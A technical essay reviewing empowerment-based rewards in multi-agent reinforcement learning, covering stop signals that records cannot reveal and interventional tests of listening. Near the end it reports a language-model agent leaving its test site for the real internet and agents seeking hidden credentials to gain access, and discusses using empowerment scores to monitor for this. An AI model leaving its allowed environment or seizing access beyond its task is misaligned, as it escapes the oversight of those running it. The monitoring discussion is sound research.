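where o and O′ are the current and next observations. With an ideal decoder, the estimate therefore measures how much information reaches the listener's sensor, which is what Salge and Polani's earlier version of transfer empowerment measured. With three symbols its maximum is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, for a listener that follows every symbol and equally for one that ignores them all. The formula in the 2020 paper has the same problem, since its decoder sees the next state and the listener's policy takes the message from that state.

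The reward may still have affected how the listeners reacted. Before the decoder learned to read the symbol, it could have relied partly on the listener's action, and the gradient would then have made those actions more distinct. The code may also differ from the published formula. But a high estimate does not guarantee a responsive listener, so the trained listeners' behavior is better evidence than the estimate.

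### What a loose bound does to the reward

When the decoder is wrong, the estimate is too low by the average divergence between its probabilities and the true ones. For the exact copier from earlier, with ω at 50/50 and a decoder that sees only the copier's move, the true information is 0.693 nats. A decoder that gives the correct action a probability of 0.9 yields an estimate of 0.588 nats, and one that gives each action a probability of 0.5 yields 0.

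The estimate can also be negative. Suppose the copier reverses its code, going left after right and right after left. It reacts as reliably as before, so the capacity is still 0.693 nats. But a decoder that gave the correct action a probability of 0.9 under the old code now gives it only 0.1, and the estimate drops to −1.609 nats until the decoder has learned the new code. A reward based on capacity would be the same for both codes, while one based on the estimate penalises the agents for switching, even if the new code is better for the task.

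Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, for agents that learn distinct skills by making them recognisable to a decoder. The decoder has no data about new states, so its predictions there are poor and the agent gets little reward for visiting them. They train several decoders and add a bonus to the reward where the predictions differ, equal to the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If one decoder gives two skills probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the bonus is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. The bonus shrinks to zero as the decoders train on more data and their predictions converge. Agents with this bonus learned more skills in a small grid world and across 57 Atari games.

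The problem grows with the weight of the reward. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) considers an agent with K patterns of behaviour and a reward weight of β. The agent can earn β ln K in a familiar state where the decoder recognises the pattern, but about zero in a state it has never visited, so a large enough β keeps it among familiar states. According to *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020), randomness in the environment also biases the reward in one related method and leads the agent to settle on inferior solutions.

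Van der Heiden and colleagues' agents have some protection, because their decoder trains on symbols drawn from ω, including ones the speaker seldom sends. But the reactions come from the listener's current policy, so the decoder lags behind whenever that policy changes quickly.

Belikov writes the two possible shortfalls as a chain of inequalities, with the expected reward from the estimate at most the realised information, and the realised information at most the empowerment. For transfer empowerment, the middle term is the information under ω. The chain holds only for the channel that produced the samples, which here is a learned model. If the model wrongly predicts that a symbol gets through, the estimate can exceed the capacity of the real channel.

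### The 2022 experiments

Van der Heiden and colleagues built three versions of the speaker task. In all of them, the listener can accelerate in four directions or do nothing.

The simple version has three coloured landmarks and three symbols, so the speaker can use one symbol for each colour. The challenging version has six landmarks without colours and five symbols. The speaker can see the listener's position, and its best strategy is probably to send directions and update them as the listener moves. The hard version adds six obstacles, with a penalty of 1 for hitting an obstacle, and hides the landmarks from the listener.

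The researchers compared a MADDPG baseline with MADDPG plus the transfer empowerment reward, and with the social influence reward of Jaques and colleagues. After 10,000 training episodes, they measured the listener's average distance from the target and how often it hit obstacles over 100 episodes.

| Method | Simple: distance | Challenging: distance | Hard: distance | Hard: obstacle-hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
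| MADDPG (baseline) | 0.221 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.603 |
| Social influence | 0.716 | 0.949 | 1.076 | 0.220 |
| Transfer empowerment | 0.414 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.266 |

In the hard task, transfer empowerment reduced the listener's distance from the target by 15% and obstacle hits by more than half. Social influence had the lowest hit rate, but its listener stayed more than twice as far from the target. A listener that hardly approaches the target may have few chances to hit obstacles, so a low hit rate is weak evidence of good performance unless the distance is also low. Only transfer empowerment improved on the baseline in both measures.

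In the simple task, the distance instead nearly doubled, from 0.221 to 0.414. The researchers acknowledge that the extra incentive may have interfered with a simple strategy that is easy to find, which is the kind of harm they had wanted to avoid. In Lowe and colleagues' experiments, the DDPG listener that ignored its speaker had an average distance of 0.456. The numbers are only roughly comparable because the training lengths differ, but 0.414 is not good evidence that the listener was making much use of the symbols.

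The size of the bonus suggests one way the harm could arise. Suppose two of the three landmarks are to the listener's right and one is to its left. A listener taking the shortest route goes right after two of the symbols, so the capacity is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If it went up after one of those two symbols instead, all three reactions would differ and the capacity would be 1.099 nats. With no weight on the bonus, the listener gains 0.405 per step for this and loses only the extra distance. (This assumes that the estimate responds to the listener's reactions, which the published formula does not guarantee.)

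The researchers also expected transfer empowerment to speed up learning, but it did not. The methods took about the same time to reach their final performance, except for social influence, which was slower in the simple and challenging tasks.

### The wait action

Distinct reactions are useful in the hard task, unlike in the simple one. The speaker has five symbols and the listener has five actions. If each symbol reliably produces a different action, the capacity reaches its maximum of ln 5, or 1.609 nats, and the speaker can choose any of the listener's actions.

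One of the five actions is to wait. The baseline listener never waited in the episodes that van der Heiden and colleagues recorded, but the listener trained with transfer empowerment did. They suggest that waiting is hard to learn because it is harmful in most situations, and that the bias towards reacting may have kept it available as a response to a symbol that could come to mean "stop". This explanation fits the capacity formula, since a listener with four distinct reactions can reach at most ln 4, or 1.386 nats, and waiting in response to the remaining symbol raises that maximum by 0.223 nats.

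In a more direct test, they took trained listeners, fixed the speaker's symbol by hand and recorded where each listener went over ten steps. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, since the symbol no longer depends on anything the speaker sees. The baseline listener separated the symbols into directions fairly well. The listener trained with transfer empowerment obeyed them almost perfectly, and one symbol made it wait. This supports the claim that training changed the response rule, and it does not depend on the decoder. But the researchers show only a few listeners and do not calculate a capacity from the recordings, so it is unclear how typical the difference is. (Whether a listener keeps a reaction to a symbol that it almost never receives is a separate question.)

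### The 2020 experiments

Van der Heiden and colleagues (2020) used longer training, 25,000 episodes, and two versions of the speaker task. One had three landmarks, three symbols and no obstacles. The other had six landmarks, five symbols and six obstacles that only the speaker could see. The bonus covered only the speaker's influence on the listener, because there was little the speaker could usefully change to become more responsive.

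| Method | No obstacles: distance | No obstacles: targets reached | Obstacles: distance | Obstacles: targets reached | Obstacles: hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.456 | 32.0% | 0.653 | 30.1% | 60.8% |
| MADDPG | 0.133 | 92.0% | 0.260 | 40.5% | 49.4% |
| Social influence | 0.290 | 88.0% | 0.360 | 31.5% | 51.2% |
| Transfer empowerment | 0.120 | 91.1% | 0.072 | 61.1% | 31.1% |

With obstacles, the listener trained with transfer empowerment reached the target in 61.1% of episodes, compared with 40.5% for MADDPG. This agrees with the later finding that the reward helps most when the speaker has to guide the listener's movements. Without obstacles, transfer empowerment and MADDPG were about equal, whereas in the 2022 results transfer empowerment did much worse.

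Training length may explain part of the disagreement, since every method was further from the target in the 2022 results. But the distance grew more for transfer empowerment, to 3.5 times the 2020 figure, than for MADDPG, to 1.7 times, so the extra reward may slow the learning of a simple code without preventing it. However, the 2022 paper reports that performance had mostly stabilised by the end of training.

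### Joint empowerment in navigation and driving

Transfer empowerment needs a separate calculation for each ordered pair of agents, so three agents require six calculations and ten agents require ninety. For larger groups, van der Heiden and colleagues propose joint empowerment, which needs only one channel, from the combined actions of all the agents to the next state.

One test of transfer empowerment used a navigation task in which three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. Nobody tells the agents which landmark to take. An episode counts as a success if every agent is within 0.1 of a different landmark during the last five steps.

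| Method | Average distance | Collisions | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 1.324 | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| MADDPG | 1.108 | 53.3% | 80.5% |
| Social influence | 1.459 | 70.3% | 61.9% |
| Transfer empowerment | 0.857 | 43.3% | 89.9% |
| Joint empowerment | 0.957 | 13.3% | 95.9% |

In a driving simulator, three cars shared a road, and each saw only a small area around itself. At junctions, collisions fell from 12.7% with MADDPG to 5.6% with joint empowerment, and time off the road fell from 11.8% to 6.6%. On a road with obstacles, collisions fell from 31.9% to 12.4% and obstacle hits from 29.3% to 15.9%. In recorded episodes, the cars responded earlier and gave way to one another.

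These improvements are large, but they are weaker evidence about how agents react to each other than they may seem. The calculation of joint empowerment replaces every agent's policy with a hypothetical one, so the result doesn't depend on how the agents actually respond to each other. In a given position, two agents that ignore each other have the same joint empowerment as two that react perfectly.

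Joint empowerment does depend on how much room the agents have to move. Suppose each of two agents on a grid can step in four directions or stay put. If they are far apart, their 25 joint actions lead to 25 different states, and joint empowerment is ln 25, or 3.22 nats. If they stand side by side and neither can enter the other's cell, only 16 states are possible and joint empowerment falls to 2.77 nats. The reward therefore encourages agents to keep their distance, which reduces collisions. Van der Heiden and colleagues give the same explanation for the fall in near collisions, and they show an agent that passed up the nearest landmark for one further from its partner. Agents may need to watch and react to each other to keep their distance, but those reactions are a by-product of the spacing.

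Transfer empowerment tests the original idea more closely. In the navigation task, it gave the lowest average distance and a higher success rate than MADDPG (89.9% versus 80.5%), but it did less to prevent collisions.

### Weighing the evidence

The comparison with social influence cannot show that potential influence is a better reward than realised influence. In the 2022 experiments, transfer empowerment used MADDPG's centralised critic, while social influence was a decentralised method. That difference alone could explain the result. In Lowe and colleagues' experiments, switching from DDPG to MADDPG reduced the average distance from 0.456 to 0.133 with no influence reward. DDPG is a fairer baseline for a decentralised method, and in the 2020 task without obstacles, social influence reached 88.0% of targets, compared with 32.0% for DDPG. A proper comparison would add each measure to the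 same learning algorithm.

The comparison with MADDPG is sounder in 2022, because the only intended difference is the extra reward. But the learning curves average only three runs, which is few for a task in which agents either find a working code or do not, and the table of final results has no error bars. If two equally good methods each had a 50% chance of finding a code in any run, their success counts over three runs would differ by at least two 22% of the time. Lowe and colleagues used ten runs for the same task for this reason, and *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) averaged twenty in a version with five landmarks.

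Some of the 2020 baseline results were probably copied from the 2017 paper rather than run alongside the new method. In the task without obstacles, the distances for DDPG and MADDPG and the 32.0% of targets reached under DDPG match the 2017 results to the last digit. The success rate for MADDPG does not match, at 92.0% in 2020 and 84.0% in 2017. Some of the new figures are also hard to reconcile. With obstacles, the transfer empowerment listener was on average only 0.072 from the target, yet it missed in 38.9% of episodes. Without obstacles, it was farther away on average, at 0.120, but missed in only 8.9%.

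The code page has another set of results for the speaker task, in which the agents with the empowerment reward reach 98.8% of targets and hit obstacles 1.90% of the time, compared with 31.1% and 26.6% in the papers. The settings may differ, but this wide range makes it hard to say how large the benefit is. In all three sets, though, the listener trained with transfer empowerment was closer to the target on average and hit fewer obstacles than the MADDPG listener in the task with obstacles.

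### Partners from another training run

Both papers warn that agents may fail with partners they didn't train with, and both leave testing this to future work. The 2020 paper takes its training curves as a sign of robustness because all the agents keep changing as they learn. But learning also lets each agent adjust to the others gradually. A stricter test would freeze the listener and then change the speaker.

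The usual test is *cross-play*. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) defines it as training several groups of agents separately with the same algorithm, then measuring how well agents from different groups work together. A variant pairs agents trained with different algorithms.

Transfer empowerment would not be enough to pass this test in the speaker task, because the symbols' meanings are arbitrary. Five symbols can stand for five actions in 120 ways, and each gives a capacity of ln 5. If training is equally likely to produce any of these codes, a listener from another run will interpret only one symbol in five as intended, on average. It would respond reliably to the new speaker but usually go the wrong way. A responsive listener can cope when a familiar speaker sends an unexpected symbol, but to understand a new speaker it needs either a shared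 convention or time to learn the code.

Recent work on new partners concentrates on these two requirements. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), language models that write code turn written conventions into policies, including policies for Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints. Other methods train with many kinds of partner. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) constructs 24 candidate test partners for each game layout by rewarding different habits, and keeps them all out of training. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) also tests with held-out partners of this kind. It reports that its method, TALENTS, which learns to recognise a partner's strategy and adapt to it, earned the highest reward in every layout but one. Comparing such methods with transfer empowerment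 on these tests would show whether a bias towards reacting adds anything to experience with varied partners.

No one appears to have made such a comparison yet, or to have independently replicated either paper. The University of Hertfordshire's record of the 2022 paper, *Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation of Transfer Empowerment*, lists a single citation in Scopus. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2020 paper as an application of effective empowerment, although that paper's argument rests on potential influence.

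The closest recent result comes from *Wanting to be Understood*, which rewards realised information in both directions. In one task, one agent must get the other to go to the top or bottom of the screen, depending on a colour. The other agent did not follow with task reward alone, but it went to the correct end in the example episodes when the information reward was added. This is evidence that rewarding information can help a receiver learn to respond, but it does not show whether potential influence would work better than realised influence.

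Navigation would be a better test of transfer empowerment with partners from other runs than the speaker task, since another agent's position means the same thing in every run. The code page describes such a test for joint empowerment, in which one agent is paired with two from a different run. It reports that agents with the extra reward chose the nearest landmarks while MADDPG agents followed their old rule, but it does not give the number of runs. The accompanying table lists an average distance of 1.767 and a collision rate of 20.9% for MADDPG. Lowe and colleagues reported the same distance, and 0.209 collisions per episode, for agents that had trained together, so the table does not seem to measure how MADDPG agents perform with partners from another run.

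## A stop signal that is almost never sent: reactions that records of behaviour cannot show

A speaker sends a listener one of two signals at every step. It says "go" 999 times in 1,000 and "stop" once, and the listener obeys both. The listener's action reveals the signal exactly, so the realised information equals the entropy of the signals:

−0.999 log₂ 0.999 − 0.001 log₂ 0.001 = 0.0114 bits per step.

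A "stop" carries 9.97 bits, but it is so rare that it adds only 0.0100 bits to the average. The capacity is 1 bit, as with the exact copier.

If the danger never arises, the speaker never says "stop" and the realised information is 0. It is also 0 if the listener ignores the signals and always goes.

| How often the speaker says "stop" | Listener | Realised information (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
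| Once in 1,000 steps | Obeys both signals | 0.0114 | 1 |
| Once in 1,000 steps | Always goes | 0 | 0 |
| Never | Obeys both signals | 0 | 1 |
| Never | Always goes | 0 | 0 |

A stop signal is valuable for what it would do on the rare occasion when someone needs it, so capacity is the more useful measure here. Van der Heiden and colleagues had such a signal in mind when they suggested that their reward might help a listener keep its seldom-used wait action. But the capacity depends on how the listener would react to the signal, and nobody may ever have seen that reaction.

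### What a record can determine

In state s, the speaker sends signal a and the listener reacts with b with probability

p(a, b | s) = π(a | s) p(b | a, s).

If the speaker never says "stop" in s, then π("stop" | s) is 0, and so is every product that contains it, whatever the listener would have done. The obedient listener and the one that always goes therefore produce records with the same probabilities. In statistical terms, the listener's response to "stop" is not identified, because different responses would give the same distribution of data. A longer record does not help, because a million steps of "go" fit both listeners equally well.

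The same problem arises with every narrow-support policy. A record determines the rows of the channel only for the actions in the support. The capacity is still at least the mutual information the speaker could achieve by changing how often it takes the actions it already uses, and at most log₂ min { |A|, |B| }. If a speaker uses four of its five symbols, and each produces a different one of the listener's five actions, its capacity is between 2 and 2.32 bits. For the speaker that only says "go", the bounds are 0 and 1 bit, the same as they would be without the record.

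If the speaker says "stop" on average once in 1,000 steps, the listener's reaction can be identified from the records, but the data are scarce. The chance that 1,000 steps contain no "stop" is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it takes about 3,000 steps to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A single obeyed "stop" is also weak evidence that the listener reliably obeys, because a listener that obeys only half the time has a 50% chance of producing the same result, and its capacity is only 0.322 bits.

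Some records with many stops still don't show whether the listener responds to the signal. If the speaker says "stop" only when an obstacle is in plain view, the listener may be stopping for the obstacle, like the partner that followed the light instead of the sender.

### How estimators fill the gap

An estimator returns a number even when the data do not determine one. The simplest method estimates the probability of a reaction to a signal by dividing the number of times the reaction followed the signal by the number of times the speaker sent it. For a signal that never occurred, this is 0/0, so its row of reaction probabilities is undefined. An estimate of realised information gives that row zero weight and is unaffected, but capacity cannot be calculated until the row is filled. After 1,000 steps of "go", three ways of filling the row for "stop" give three different capacities for the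 same record.

| Assumption about the reaction to "stop" | Estimated capacity (bits) |
|---|---|
| The same as the reaction to "go" | 0 |
| One imaginary observation added to every count | 0.316 |
| Obedience | 1 |

Using a neural network introduces an assumption of this kind even if nobody chooses it. A discrete message usually enters a network as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the message sent and a 0 for each of the others. Ordinary training changes the weights on an input in proportion to the input's value. If the speaker never says "stop", that input is always 0, and its weights keep their random starting values. The network will still predict a reaction to "stop", but the prediction comes partly from those random values and partly from what the network learned about "go". Networks with different starting values may give different predictions, which is a useful warning, but they can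 also give the same wrong one.

The hypothetical policy ω does not solve this problem, because it would choose "stop" half the time only in a calculation. In the training algorithm of van der Heiden and colleagues, that calculation relies on the learned transition model. If the model was not trained on "stop", it may predict that the listener hears "go", and an obedient listener will then look unresponsive. The stored steps may include some from early in training, when the speaker still varied its symbols, which would reduce this risk. Agents that cannot run their partner's network, such as those with a learned model of the others in the Cleanup and Harvest games, also have to predict the reaction, so the calculation tests their model of the partner rather than the partner itself. Maximising over ω can make the error worse, since it favours the signals predicted to produce the most distinct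 reactions, including signals for which the prediction is wrong.

### Sending the signal on purpose

The direct remedy is to force the stop signal and observe the response. If a listener obeys all of 59 forced stops, we can be 95% confident that it obeys at least 95% of the time, because a less obedient listener would have less than a 5% chance of obeying all 59. If it also always goes on "go", the capacity is then at least 0.857 bits. Waiting for 59 stops without forcing them would take about 59,000 steps.

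Forced tests require control of the channel, and each one halts a listener that should have kept going. Testing each of 20 messages 59 times in each of 100 kinds of situation would take 118,000 tests. Someone has to decide which signals to test, and may leave out the one that matters. If the listener is a network that the experimenter can run, testing takes almost no effort, because one pass through the network gives the exact probability of every action.

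Occasional random actions need no such decision. If the speaker picks its signal at random in 2% of steps, it will say "stop" at random in about 1% of all steps, so 59 stops will take about 5,900 steps. The tests happen in the situations that ordinary play produces, and the random choice rules out confounding. The number of needless stops is the same as with forced tests. If the listener is still learning, however, random stops may also change how it reacts. Suppose that, in every 1,000 steps, one stop is genuine and ten are random. Obeying is then worthwhile only if a genuine stop prevents more than about ten times the loss that a needless one causes. Otherwise the listener will learn to ignore the signal, and the test will destroy the reaction it was meant to detect. Freezing the listener's policy during the test avoids this.

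A listener can also train with many different speakers, some of which say "stop" more often. This is the most demanding remedy. Van der Heiden and colleagues note that training with a population of partners takes a lot of engineering, partly because policy parameters that suited one stage of training may be a poor starting point for the next. The advantage is that the listener learns what signals mean from varied play, in which speakers have real reasons for sending them. But varied partners help only if they differ in which signals they ever send. If they have all learned a task in which danger never arises, perhaps none of them says "stop".

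Forced tests are the best choice when the signal is known and the listener has finished learning. Random actions are better for finding reactions that nobody thought to test, and varied partners are better for teaching the reaction.

### Tests that intervene on messages

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed that records of behaviour can mislead. It distinguishes *positive signalling*, in which an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, in which messages change the receiver's behaviour. The agents exchanged messages and then acted simultaneously, in games with new random payoffs every round. With two actions each, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202 nats, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans. But the figure was still 0.198 when the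 researchers replaced every message with a random one before delivery throughout training. The messages matched the actions because the same network layers produced both. With separate networks for messages and actions, the figure fell to 0.028.

To measure listening, they compute the *causal influence of communication*. In each test game, the procedure gives the receiver every possible message in turn and reads off its action probabilities. It then weights each message by the speaker's probability of sending it and calculates the mutual information. In at least 89% of games, the result was within 2% of the value for messages that have no effect. (That value should be 0, but the paper gives the logarithm of the number of messages, so its figures seem to include a constant.)

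Forcing the messages fills in the missing row, but the score then weights each response by how often the speaker sends that message, so it again measures only realised influence. For the obedient listener, the score is 0.0114 bits if the speaker says "stop" once in 1,000 steps and 0 if it never does, even though the procedure has recorded the listener obeying "stop". Running the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on the same table of responses would give the capacity of 1 bit, with no further tests. The paper's formal definition of positive listening is closer to capacity than its measure is. It requires only that some message changes the receiver's behaviour compared with an empty one, regardless of how often the speaker sends that message.

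Lowe and colleagues warn that listening is difficult to detect without intervening. One earlier measure is calculated from how often each message occurs together with each of the receiver's actions. In their example, this measure misses the listening even though messages are frequent. One agent always announces its action truthfully, and the other responds in the best way for that round's payoffs. Because the payoffs are random, each announcement precedes each response equally often overall, so the measure is 0.

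Later work still uses records. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. This works poorly for rare signals. With the obedient listener, always predicting "go" is right 99.9% of the time, so a classifier that uses the signals can be at most 0.1 percentage points more accurate.

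The replacement message also matters. Lowe and colleagues point out that a trained network may fail when all messages are set to zero only because it has never seen such an input, even if the messages contained nothing useful. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, avoid this problem by using realistic replacements. They study language models that pass internal representations to each other instead of text. For each test problem, the receiving model gets the sender's message about that problem, the sender's message about a different problem, a message it generated itself, or no message.

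On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, messages lowered the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B by only 1.00 percentage point. Messages about the wrong problem lowered it by 6.17 points, and having the right content recovered 5.17 of those points. On the harder MATH-500, messages raised accuracy by 15.00 points, and messages about another problem still raised it by 8.33. More than half of the apparent benefit therefore did not depend on what the sender had worked out about the problem. The samples were small, with 100 and 60 problems respectively.

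Zhang and Emu describe their question as capacity versus usage, but they use "capacity" to mean how much a representation can hold. Their replacement messages are ones the sender actually produces for other problems. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means the audit would not detect a reaction to a message the sender never produces.

### Separate rewards for signalling and listening

In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) turned speaking and listening into training objectives. They wanted to help agents get out of a state in which the speaker's symbols mean nothing and the listener ignores them.

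The signalling objective rewards the speaker for using all its messages about equally often overall, while keeping the randomness of its choice in any given situation near a target. The listening objective rewards the listener for acting differently from how it would act without the messages. To estimate how it would act without them, the researchers run the listener's network with zeros in place of the messages and train that output to match the listener's average behaviour. Because the network has trained on these zeros, they are not an unfamiliar input.

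In one task, the speaker and listener each see a handwritten digit, and the listener has to give the sum of the two digits. Eccles and colleagues did 50 runs of each setting and counted a run as good if the final reward was above 0.2 (agents that do not communicate can get 0.1). In the other task, Treasure Hunt, one agent can see where a treasure is and the other can reach it.

| Training objective added | Good runs, adding digits | Good runs, Treasure Hunt |
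|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Rewarding the speaker for social influence produced no good runs with the digits and no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt. Eccles and colleagues explain that, for a fixed listener, the most influential way of sending messages may have nothing to do with what the speaker sees. Rewarding the listener works better because it gives the speaker a reason to send useful messages.

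But neither objective would protect a stop signal. The signalling objective pushes the speaker to say "stop" about half the time. The listening objective adds up the absolute differences between the listener's action probabilities with and without the message. If the speaker says "stop" with probability p and the listener obeys, this sum averages 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when p is one half and 0.004 when p is 0.001. The incentive to keep obeying is 250 times weaker for the rare signal, and it is zero if the speaker never sends it. Eccles and colleagues intend the objectives mainly to get agents to start using a channel, and they say that most ways of reacting to messages do not help with the task. Preserving a rare reaction would require presenting the listener with "stop" more often than the speaker sends it, which the updates in transfer empowerment are meant to do by drawing signals from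 ω.

They also tested their trained agents by intervening on the messages. After 100 steps of Treasure Hunt, they replaced all messages with the symbol most strongly associated with one tunnel. In a typical run, the second agent's average time to reach that tunnel fell from 100.6 to 36.1 steps. This is good evidence that the agent acts on the symbol. They had chosen a symbol whose meaning they could read from the record, but the same test would work with one that the speaker never sends.

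### Instrumental empowerment

Two recent papers use empowerment to score agents after training. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, want to know how much each agent contributes to the others when no reward is available. Their method takes a step in which all agents act at once and processes the actions one at a time. After each action, it compares how uncertain the remaining agents' policies are with how uncertain they were before:

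score = H(partner's action before) − H(partner's action after).

It averages this over steps and over the orders in which the agents could have acted.

The paper defines *instrumental empowerment* as a capacity, the largest mutual information with a partner's action that any policy of the acting agent could achieve. It then argues that the score equals the mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows, and matches instrumental empowerment only if that policy already maximises the information. With the obedient listener, the speaker would meet this condition only by saying "go" and "stop" equally often. The score therefore measures realised influence, despite the title, and a trained agent with a narrow policy will usually not meet the condition.

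In practice, the score does not always match mutual information either. Mutual information is never negative, but Selmonaj and colleagues report negative scores for actions that left partners less certain. A match would require the first entropy to be that of the partner's action averaged over everything the acting agent might do, but the method uses the partner's policy before the action takes effect. If a listener is certain to go, hears "stop" and is then certain to stop, its entropy is 0 both before and after, so the score is 0 even though the signal has completely reversed its behaviour. Selmonaj and colleagues recognise that entropy does not capture such changes. They also calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between policies, which would be 1 bit for the reversal, but only on a step when the speaker actually says "stop".

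They tested the method on three games. In a foraging game, all the agents must surround the same apple before they can load it. Over 500 episodes, agents' actions tended to make their teammates both more certain what to do and more likely to succeed. In 500 episodes of tag, approaching predators made the prey more certain what to do, presumably to flee, while its prospects got worse. In 50 matches of simulated football, the players had no noticeable average effect on the certainty or prospects of the player with the ball, although that player often changed strategy. Higher certainty can thus accompany help or harm, so interpreting the score requires some knowledge of the game.

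### Empowerment estimates for language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, propose empowerment as a measure of general capability that does not require anyone to design goals or rewards. Their main quantity is "effective empowerment", the average over visited states of

I(aₜ ; s* | sₜ),

where s* is a future state a random number of steps ahead. The agent's own policy generates both the actions and the future states, so this is realised information. Yang and colleagues, who use the same quantity in their work on assistants, state explicitly that it is the mutual information and not its maximum.

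The estimation method, EELMA, converts text observations and actions into lists of numbers. It then trains networks to pick out the true future observation from a set that includes observations from other runs, once with the agent's action as a clue and once without. The difference between the two scores estimates the information in the action. In small text games, Song and colleagues could also calculate the information from counts, and EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. When they paraphrased the observations, the counting method had a separate state for each wording, and its typical error in a grid world was 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 bits for EELMA.

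They calculate capacity only for the text games. They run the actions in the game itself, estimate the channel from the results and apply the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. With more boxes in the grid world or more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, agents realised a smaller share of the capacity and earned less reward. Having both measures is useful because a low realised figure alone could mean either that the game offers few options or that the agent uses them badly.

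Within the games, realised information followed performance closely. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, realised information fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle, and reward fell too. They also compared four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on the web-browsing tasks of WebArena. In three of the four kinds of site, the rank correlation between realised information and reward was 0.83 to 0.94. Shopping sites showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39.

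The exceptions show that a realised measure can be high even when an agent fails, if its actions lead to many different outcomes. Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the Reddit tasks but had a high score, because in 40% of its runs it left the test site for the real internet and reached many irrelevant pages. In a test of customer-service agents, the score rose with model size for airline tasks, from 0.59 to 0.74. For retail tasks, where all the models failed at least 93% of the time, smaller models scored higher because they made up many invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message.

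The score's correlation with capability also depends on giving agents varied goals. EELMA does not take the goals as input, so it counts differences in action that come from different goals as variation. If every run had the same goal, a perfect agent could always take the same action in a given state and score 0, while a less competent agent whose actions varied and led to different results would score higher. The score is therefore unsuitable for comparing agents that specialise in one task.

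Song and colleagues suggest using the score to watch for agents that gain more control than intended. In their test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage a shop's website. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094, which is negative because of approximation error. The method picked out an important action without anyone labelling it.

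GPT-4o-mini never logged in during its 182 runs, so its record contains no example of what it would do with a valid password, just as the speaker's record contains no "stop". A high score can alert a monitor that an agent has begun to use new access, but a low score is not evidence that it has no access it could use.

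## Several agents in one environment: potential influence that cannot all be used at once

The capacities so far described one sender whose surroundings, including its partner, responded by fixed rules. When several agents act at once, each agent's channel also depends on what the others do. Suppose two agents each press a button marked 0 or 1, and a lamp lights only if their choices differ (an exclusive-or).

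If the second agent always presses 0, the lamp shows the first agent's choice exactly, and the first agent's capacity is 1 bit. The same is true if the second agent always presses 1, because a lamp that shows the opposite is just as informative. But suppose the second agent presses 1 with probability q and nobody sees which button it pressed. The first agent's capacity is then

C = 1 − H(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of the second agent's choice. At q = 0.5, the lamp is on half the time whatever the first agent does, and its capacity is 0.

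| How often each agent presses 1 | Each agent's capacity (bits) | Each agent's realised information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| 1% of the time | 0.919 | 0.060 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.211 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 0.143 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

When both agents always press 0, each has 1 bit of empowerment, which makes 2 bits in total. Yet the lamp has only two states, so the pair can never set more than 1 bit. Write A and B for the two choices and R for the lamp. If the agents choose independently,

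I(A; R) + I(B; R) ≤ I(A, B; R) ≤ H(R) ≤ 1 bit.

Each empowerment value is correct on its own, since either agent could control the lamp if the other kept still. Their sum is misleading because it counts both possibilities, which cannot occur together.

### How one agent's variety becomes another's noise

Suppose both agents always press 0, and a designer starts to reward the first agent for realised information. The first agent's best policy is to press each button half the time, which earns it 1 bit. This policy reduces the second agent's capacity from 1 bit to 0, although the second agent's buttons and the lamp work as before.

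If the designer rewards both agents, both can end up with no influence. The first agent's realised information is H(R) − H(B), and it cannot affect H(B), so it does best by making the lamp as unpredictable as possible. Pressing each button half the time achieves this whatever the second agent does. The same is true for the second agent. Once both agents choose this way, neither has any influence, and neither can regain it by changing only its own policy.

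They would do better if each pressed 1 about 12% of the time, which gives each 0.214 bits. But an agent whose partner does this can get 0.471 bits by pressing 1 half the time instead, so the arrangement does not last. They would do better still by taking turns, with each agent varying its choice in half of the rounds while the other holds its choice fixed. If everyone knows whose turn it is, each averages 0.5 bits.

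Rewarding empowerment does not create this race here. Each agent's capacity depends only on the other agent's policy, so an agent gains nothing by varying its own policy, and two settled agents can both keep their 1 bit of capacity.

### What to assume about the others

An agent's empowerment in a shared environment therefore has no value until one says how the others behave.

| Assumption about the second agent | First agent's capacity (bits) |
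|---|---|
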